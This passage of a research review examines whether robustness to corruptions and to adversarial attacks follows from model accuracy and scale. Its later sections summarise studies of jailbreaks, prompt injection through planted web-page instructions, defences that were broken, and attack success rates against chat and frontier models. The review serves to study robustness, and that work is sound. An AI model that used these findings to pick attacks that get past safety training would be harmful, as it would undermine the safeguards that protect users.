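
Finally, someone has to decide what score is good enough. Corso and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the permitted failure rate can be as low as one per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night. A backup system makes the target easier to verify. If a model fails once in 100,000 hours and the backup misses one in 10,000 of those failures, together they meet the target, and testers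 can check each figure in a reasonable time. But they have to measure the second figure in conditions where the model fails, because the same fog may blind both systems' cameras.

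## Whether robustness to corruptions follows from accuracy

People who expect better models to cope with fog, blur and typing errors may mean that more accurate models will also be more accurate on corrupted inputs, or that the gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted inputs will close. If only the first is true, improving accuracy still makes models safer in bad conditions, but a model's accuracy on clean inputs will continue to overstate its accuracy on corrupted ones.

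### Classifiers on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich gathered evidence on both claims using ImageNet-C, their set of artificially corrupted photographs. The table shows their results for AlexNet and two ResNets, a later family of image classifiers. All three networks were trained only on clean images. The last two columns can be calculated from the corruption errors and AlexNet's raw error rates.

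| Classifier | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean error on corrupted images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 35.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 66.9% | 36.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 61.0% | 37.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on corrupted images fell by about 18 points, which supports the first claim. But error on clean images fell by almost 20 points, so the gap between the two grew slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on images in general. Judging by the relative mCE, robustness itself seemed to have declined a little.

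Whether robustness declined from AlexNet to ResNet-50 depends on how it is measured. AlexNet kept 37% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images and ResNet-50 kept 51%, so robustness improved when measured by the ratio that Corso and colleagues use. But corruption multiplied AlexNet's errors by 1.8 and ResNet-50's by 2.6, which makes the decline look much worse than the relative mCE does. The result also varied with the type of corruption. Brightness changes lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 13 points and ResNet-50's by only 8, while JPEG compression lowered them by 17 and 23.

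Larger networks in the same tests did better on all of these measures. ResNeXt-101 had a clean error of 21.0% and a relative mCE of 80.1%, so corruption raised its error less than it raised AlexNet's. But accuracy did not fully explain robustness, because DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE (73.4%) than ResNet-50 despite its higher clean error (25.6%).

Methods meant to improve robustness had mixed results. Adding images repainted in other styles to ResNet-50's training data lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3%. Removing noise from images before classifying them raised it from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because this also blurred fine detail in images that had no noise.

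### Accuracy on the line

In a much larger experiment, Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, and for many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The fitted line is

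Φ⁻¹(accuracy under the shift) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for on this scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
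| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects, to estimate their pose | The same kind of images with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

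Training longer, adding more data of the same kind, or changing a network's size moved models along the line but not off it. This is good evidence for the first claim. A developer who raises ordinary accuracy in any of these ways can expect higher accuracy under many shifts too.

Miller and colleagues simulated a two-class task in which the line has a slope a of 0.7 and b is practically zero. Here is what that line predicts for the gap as a model improves.

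| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the shift | Gap in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 15 |

All four models are on the same line, yet the gap widens among the weaker models and then narrows among the stronger ones. Whether progress appears to make models more fragile or to be solving the problem therefore depends on which models are tested. The factor by which the shift multiplies errors keeps growing, however. An engineer who relies on the 99.9% figure would see fifteen times as many mistakes as expected under the shift, even though the gap looks small.

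### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found shifts that the line does not describe. Among models that classified 95% of ordinary tissue images correctly, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%, so a hospital that chose its model by ordinary accuracy could get one that does no better than guessing. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images, known as strong data augmentation, reduced it but did not eliminate it.

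The other main exception was random noise in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise independently to every pixel, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93.

Their theory predicts this difference. It treats each class as a cloud of points with the same spread in all directions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the probit accuracies then fall close to a line with slope α/γ, and the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all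 in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes the shape of their clouds. This noise hurts a classifier more if it relies on the directions in which photographs hardly vary.

The theory also assumes that nobody chose the direction of the shift with the classifier in mind. An attacker does choose it that way, so the line is no reason to expect accurate models to resist attacks.

### Corruption tests and natural shifts

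If ordinary accuracy predicts most of a model's accuracy under a shift, a better score there may reveal nothing special about its robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy that the line predicts

For example, the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers predicted that one very accurate network would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

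Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had modifications meant to make them robust. Several of these modifications worked well on artificial corruptions such as simulated snow and blur. But the models that did well on these corruptions mostly did no better on ImageNetV2, a new set of ordinary photographs, than their standard accuracy predicted. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond that prediction. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to small adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

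Extra training data was the main exception, though its benefits were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 times the usual number of images had −0.23. Using only part of the standard training set lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness, so variety may matter more than quantity. Training on artificially altered images did help with a natural shift in one case, putting a network 11.2 points above the line on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

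Effective robustness can mislead readers who don't also check accuracy. In one of the two tests on similar-looking frames of the same video, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but their accuracy under the shift averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same networks after ordinary training. They lost less accuracy from the shift mainly because their accuracy was already much lower before it.

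These results weaken the case for using corruption tests as a proxy for every real-world change. They matter less to someone concerned only with fog, since a network that handles simulated fog may well handle real fog. The comparison also averages over many corruptions, some of which predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others.

### How a better score can mean a worse model

The relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels in the training data with features irrelevant to the right answer.

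One experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, and each training label was corrupted with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted test. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive when the labels were clean, and it stayed positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had memorised every label. Experiments with coloured handwritten digits showed the same pattern, but the negative correlation appeared only at higher rates of label noise.

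A calculation shows how memorising wrong labels can do this. Suppose a linear classifier labels an input positive if its score is above zero, and correctly gives one input a score of 3. To fit its mislabelled examples, the classifier has also put a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 irrelevant features. On ordinary inputs, these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so together they typically move the score by only about 0.3. A shift that lowers each of these features by 0.5 lowers the score by 5, to −2, and the classifier gets the input wrong.

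Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version, in which the probability of an error on such an input is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here m is the number of irrelevant features in use, their weights are between τ and M in size, γ is the average push against the weights, σ is how much the push varies, and C is the highest score. With σ = 1, the example gives Γ = 20, so an error is practically certain. Memorising more mislabelled examples tends to spread weight over more features, which raises m. This is why extra data lowered accuracy under the shift in a simulation with label noise, while ordinary accuracy rose.

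The argument holds only if the shift systematically pushes against the weights. If each feature in the example moved by 0.5 in a random direction, the total effect on the score would be about 0.16. Miller and colleagues assume random directions in their theory, so the two results don't contradict each other. A label noise rate of 0.5 is also extreme. The line can reverse, but the long list of shifts on which it holds suggests that this is unusual.

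### Vision-language models in 2026

Most of those classifiers are small by current standards, and they only had to name what was in a picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 49 kinds of alteration, most at three levels of severity, for a total of 133 settings. The table shows nine open models on MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the mean loss is calculated from the published scores. The mCE is relative to Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet.

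| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean loss in points | Largest loss in points | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 70.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 31.7 | 81.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 33.1 | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 | 77.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 78.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 92.0% |
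| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 98.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 32.1 | 100.0% |

The results again support the first claim. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and mCE is about −85%, so more accurate models tended to make fewer mistakes on altered images. This is partly automatic, because the average alteration lowers accuracy so little that mCE mostly reflects clean accuracy. Clean accuracy correlated at about −51% with the mean loss of accuracy and −19% with the largest loss. With only nine models, either of these two correlations could be due to chance, so the second claim remains open.

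On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that relies more on reasoning, the more accurate models tended to lose more accuracy when the images were corrupted. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 40.7% of clean questions correctly and lost up to 14.5 points, while Molmo2-8B answered 31.2% correctly and lost at most 5.6. Molmo2-8B was only 7.4 points more accurate with the images than without them, so corrupting them could not lower its accuracy much. The stronger models' larger losses therefore come partly from their better use of the images.

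An alteration that looks mild to a person may still harm a model's performance. Slight glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening. Resampling the image caused the largest drops. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, though some of these errors may not be real mistakes, since doing so can change the right answer to a question about what is above or below something.

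Other tests also suggest that size alone does not close the gap. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found that models with 7 billion and half a billion parameters both lost 3 points under moderate blur, though the test used only 100 images. Targeted training seems to help. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a model trained to recover information from damaged image features lost 3.1 points under severe noise, while the ordinary version lost 4.5. The specially trained model was also slightly more accurate on clean images.

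*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models typically exceed human accuracy on slightly distorted images, and that accuracy falls for both models and people as the distortion increases.

### Misspelled, reordered and reworded text

The comparison is harder for language models because a question can be altered in many ways without changing its answer, such as by adding typing errors. Models have improved more against some of these changes than others.

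In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. They recorded how much accuracy each model lost to the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, and averaged this loss over the benchmarks. The loss fell from 9.3 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to 7.5 for one with 32 billion, and from 9.4 to 7.1 between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. Making a model eight or nine times larger removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the loss. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points. GPT-5 lost 9.3, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three damaging changes fell only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

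Milder corruptions do less harm and give the second claim better support. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on French questions with missing accents, missing apostrophes or typos in up to about a tenth of their words. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Qwen3-14B and 0.7 for Qwen3-32B. The number of wrong answers rose by 7% in the smallest model and 4% in the largest, so the harm was smaller in the largest model by either measure. Larger Gemma models also lost less accuracy, but the percentage rise in their wrong answers did not shrink steadily with size. The Brier score did not consistently worsen less in larger models of either family.

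*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar pattern for heavy typos, which changed 16.0% of answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% from one with 9 billion. However, size does not reliably predict robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that typos lowered the score of the most accurate model on one test by 11.7 points and that of another model of about the same size by 1.3. That comparison used one random set of typos, so the exact figures could change. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors inside Korean syllables still harmed two much larger models more than missing spaces did.

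Models have made clearer progress on reordered premises. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers in 2024 found that changing the order of a problem's premises could lower performance by more than 30%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that shuffling premises changes the accuracy of several GPT models by at most 1.4 points. The tasks differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Also rewording the premises, for example by changing "in front of" to "behind" and swapping the objects, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. But *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) finds that order still significantly affects accuracy on every type of puzzle it tests, although shuffling helps on one type.

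Ordinary paraphrases usually have little effect on average accuracy. In *Brittlebench* they lowered most models' accuracy by about a point or less, although GPT-5's fell by 5.7 points. But individual answers can change even when average accuracy doesn't. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about tissue slides and found no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. With GPT-5-mini, adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

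*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this instability by asking each question in several wordings. The share of questions that a model gets right in every wording generally rises with its ordinary accuracy. The share it gets right in at least one wording is higher than its average accuracy on the original wording, and this difference grows among middling models and shrinks among the strongest. The gap along Miller and colleagues' line rises and falls in a similar way, which again suggests that a comparison's result depends on how good its models already are.

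### What would settle each claim

To test the first claim, researchers would take models from several developers, with a wide range of ordinary accuracy, and compare them on the same corrupted inputs. The claim would fail for a given corruption if the more accurate models did no better on it. It has already failed on the tissue slides, so it does not hold for every shift, but the evidence for it is strong for most of the others. A developer deciding whether to replace an old model needs to know, more specifically, how often a more accurate successor does worse on the corruptions that matter to its users.

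To test the second claim, researchers would have to choose in advance how to measure the gap. If they subtract accuracies, the gap will probably close as models approach 100%, even if newer models stay on the same line as older ones. A stricter test is whether errors on corrupted inputs fall at least as fast as errors on clean ones. The classifiers from AlexNet to ResNet-50 failed that test, while the Qwen models passed it on mildly misspelled French. Researchers would also check whether newer models are above the older models' line, to find out whether robustness has improved.

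Such a test should include the strongest current models, which the existing evidence lacks. Saxena and colleagues tested only open models, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025. The test would also need to use several random versions of each corruption and have people confirm that the altered inputs still have the same answers.

Even if models did as well on corrupted inputs as on clean ones, this would not show that higher accuracy was the reason, because developers may have trained them on misspelled text or blurred pictures. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models trained with and without such inputs that have the same accuracy on clean ones.

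## Whether resistance to attack follows from capability

More accurate models usually make fewer mistakes on foggy or blurred images, but researchers have known since 2013 that accuracy does not necessarily help against an attacker. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained several classifiers to read handwritten digits, then searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the classifier misread it. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was usually hard to see.

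The table gives the size of a change as the typical difference per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Classifier | Error on ordinary test images | Average change that brings accuracy to 0% | Errors caused by random noise of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.6% |
| Linear, with weights kept very small | 20% | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Network with two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 5% |
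| Network with two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 3.1% |

Random noise five times the size of the attack barely affected the networks, which is why ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. The two-layer networks made about a fifth as many errors as the first linear classifier, but changes of about the same size defeated both. The least accurate classifier in the table required the largest changes to defeat.

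Larger networks were no safer. Changes averaging 0.0065 were enough to make AlexNet label photographs of various objects as ostriches. Networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on entirely different examples also misclassified some altered images, so the mistakes were not only the result of one particular training run. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results were not learning the concepts that determine the right label.

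### The record of defences

Adversarial training was the first defence to withstand attacks well. Mądry and colleagues started with a digit-recognition network that had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

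A network evidently needs spare capacity to become robust, as well as training that uses that capacity to resist attacks. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, very small networks learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave every image the same label, while larger ones resisted attacks better. Larger networks trained only on clean images also got better at resisting one-step attacks, especially attacks that changed the image only slightly.

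*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argues that even on handwritten digits, every existing network could still be fooled by changes that were small or made no sense to a person.

Most other defences did much worse once somebody attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which stops attacks that rely on it without correcting the classifier's mistakes. Using better attacks that stayed within the limits on attackers specified for each defence, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only because their attack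 on it was imperfect.

Both defences that did not rely on hidden gradients used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and the other kept 15% against attacks limited to smaller perturbations. Critics have the easier task, because one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Defences for language models have since failed in the same way. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2025 in which Nasr and others broke 12 recent defences by designing attacks for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2018 study of defences, said of the field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere"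 (quoted in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). This is slightly unfair to adversarial training, which has kept much of its claimed benefit.

### How far scale can take adversarial training

Perhaps adversarial training just needs larger networks and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the results with

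loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, and the other letters are constants for a given quality of training image. As N and D grow, the terms that contain them shrink towards zero, but E remains. If E is above zero, no amount of scaling gives a perfect score.

Bartoldson and colleagues used such formulas to choose the size of a new network, which classified 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under attack, up from the previous record of 71.1% under attack. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

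This figure is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude, so its exact value is unreliable, and a better training method would change it. But ordinary accuracy on the same small photographs is already close to 100%, which makes it hard to believe that robustness simply follows accuracy after a delay.

The predicted ceiling is partly due to invalid images in the test. Three of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Based on these labels, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.5% and people would score about 96.5%.

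A 17-point gap therefore remains, even on images that people can recognise. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because the attack searched for the network's mistakes, not theirs. Three researchers are also a very small sample.

Scale has helped on larger photographs too. According to Zaremba and colleagues, AdvXL, a 2024 project, trained a network with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet against attacks with a budget of 4 out of 255, more than 10 percentage points above earlier work. But AdvXL scaled up adversarial training, so its success doesn't show that a larger network would become robust without that training.

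### A geometric explanation

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes a reason accurate networks stay easy to fool. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static. Photographs of cats occupy a thin region in which images vary in only about 20 independent ways.

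The paper compares this region with the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. It samples the set by starting from random static and adjusting the pixels until the network is confident. One of its measures of dimension is

effective dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is only 1.4, since most of the variation is in one direction.

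Natural images of one class score about 10 on this measure. In an ordinary network that was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack, each class scored about 3,060. The network therefore confidently recognises cats in an enormous number of images that look like static to people. The paper calls this exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

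To see how this could make a network fragile, imagine that the set for one class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, the gap is the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the average square of that difference is 1/6. In the remaining directions, there is a gap only if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

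With d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random images. When the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the distance falls to about 50 in the paper's simulation. So a "cat" set with more dimensions is closer to other images, and a picture of a dog needs less change to reach it.

The toy model does not fully account for a successful attack, because an attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3, far less than 50. The model supports only the direction of the effect, which the paper tests on 18 real networks from the RobustBench leaderboard.

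Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random images were further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had an effective dimension of about 250, far above that of natural images. Most samples from their sets still looked like static, but a few from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

The paper also examined CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of images and captions. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the sets of images CLIP matched to descriptions had an effective dimension above 135,000, and the set for a string of meaningless letters was as large as those for real descriptions. Broad training had not made CLIP's concepts any narrower. This makes sense if training rewards a model only for its behavior on natural images, which occupy almost none of the space.

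The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't establish that high dimension causes the fragility. Adversarial training may reduce both the dimension and the fragility through some other change. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without training the network on attacks, and measure whether robust accuracy rises. The paper suggests that the same geometry may apply to text, but it includes no measurements of language models.

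### Superhuman play with a hole in it

Go programs may be a fairer test than image classifiers of whether great capability brings resistance to attack. They play far better than any person, and they learn by playing against copies of themselves that exploit their mistakes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program. It won by steering the game into positions that KataGo badly misjudged.

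Go programs have proved difficult to defend against attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and others tried training on positions built by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program.

I find this the clearest evidence against the idea that enough ability brings robustness. KataGo was skilled at Go by ordinary standards, but its experience came from opponents that played like itself. It had little practice against opponents that played badly in ways that exploited its weaknesses. A more general system that could notice something odd and stop to work it out might still do better.

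### Larger language models

Earlier evidence on whether larger language models resist attacks better was mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the question using models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned most of them to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and then let attackers add a short string of text to each input. They counted attacks only on inputs the model had classified correctly beforehand, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count against it.

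Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

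Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and more rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

Size did help models resist attacks somewhat different from those in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against text added at the end of the input, then tested them with the text inserted nine-tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. When the added text came at the beginning, models of every size did badly.

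They also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For a fixed success rate, the attacker's computation grew roughly as a power of the defender's:

attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)^s

In every model Howe and colleagues studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute on adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. However, attacks on larger models took more compute to begin with. Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues, but defenders did not have it with any model they tested.

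Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly compared chat models, using harmful requests. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded within ten steps on 200 requests. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
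| Tulu 3, 8B, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after further training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4B, with reinforcement learning for safety | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Increasing the size of Qwen2.5 fourteenfold made the gradient search less successful but hardly affected the attacks that need less computation. The computation needed for the gradient search to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. Much of that rise occurred because each step against a larger model takes more computation.

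The Tulu results are more informative about causes because the model stays the same size throughout. Training on example answers, which include refusals of harmful requests, cut attack success rates by at least half. Later training stages, which had other objectives, undid much of the improvement. A developer who tested only after the first stage would badly overestimate the finished model's resistance to attack.

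Safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to rewritten requests but nearly doubled the success rate of the gradient search. That search ran for only ten steps. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that its usual settings involve 500 gradient calculations, so the lower rates in the gradient-search column may reflect a search that stopped too early.

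### More computation at answer time

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes these models harder to attack, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from 2024. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

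The best evidence that greater ability can bring resistance to attack comes from tests in which models used more computation for reasoning, which also improves their ordinary answers. In one set of tasks, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker used text to try to make them answer 42. In another, they looked up facts on web pages that contained planted instructions. For many such tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation.

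The improvement depended on having clear rules. Attackers asking for harmful information could often word the request so that even people disagreed about whether answering would break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues point out that before a model can apply rules to an unusual case, it must be able to tell instructions from data, and it must have rules and know them. Their results concern only the model's ability to apply rules it already knows to such cases.

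Reasoning also did little to protect models against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, report that on one set of attacked photographs, more computation only reduced the attacker's success rate against a vision-capable version of o1 from 46% to 39%. They suspect that reasoning can't counter an attack if the model has already misread the image.

To test this, researchers compared three related vision-language models, one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with a lot. They told each model to ignore any text in an image, then tried to make it repeat the text with an attack. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is further from giving the output the attacker wants.

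After 300 steps of the attack, the instruction had raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 in the model with the most adversarial training. In the moderately trained model, it made almost no difference (7.0 against 7.2). The attack succeeded against the model without adversarial training even with the instruction. Each figure averages only two runs, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. A reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images.

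Robustness training and capability therefore seem to multiply each other's effects, at least for images. This may explain why Zaremba and colleagues got such good results with text. The o1 models had already learned to handle instructions in ordinary language, and most of the attacks were written in it.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only while attackers could not see the reasoning. Once attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Whoever deploys a model decides whether to hide its reasoning, so part of the protection comes from outside the model.

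### Frontier models and the causes of their resistance

Recent attack success rates for frontier models are much lower than those for the small chat models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports rates of 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 25 attempts on Fable 5 and 8 on Fable 5.1.

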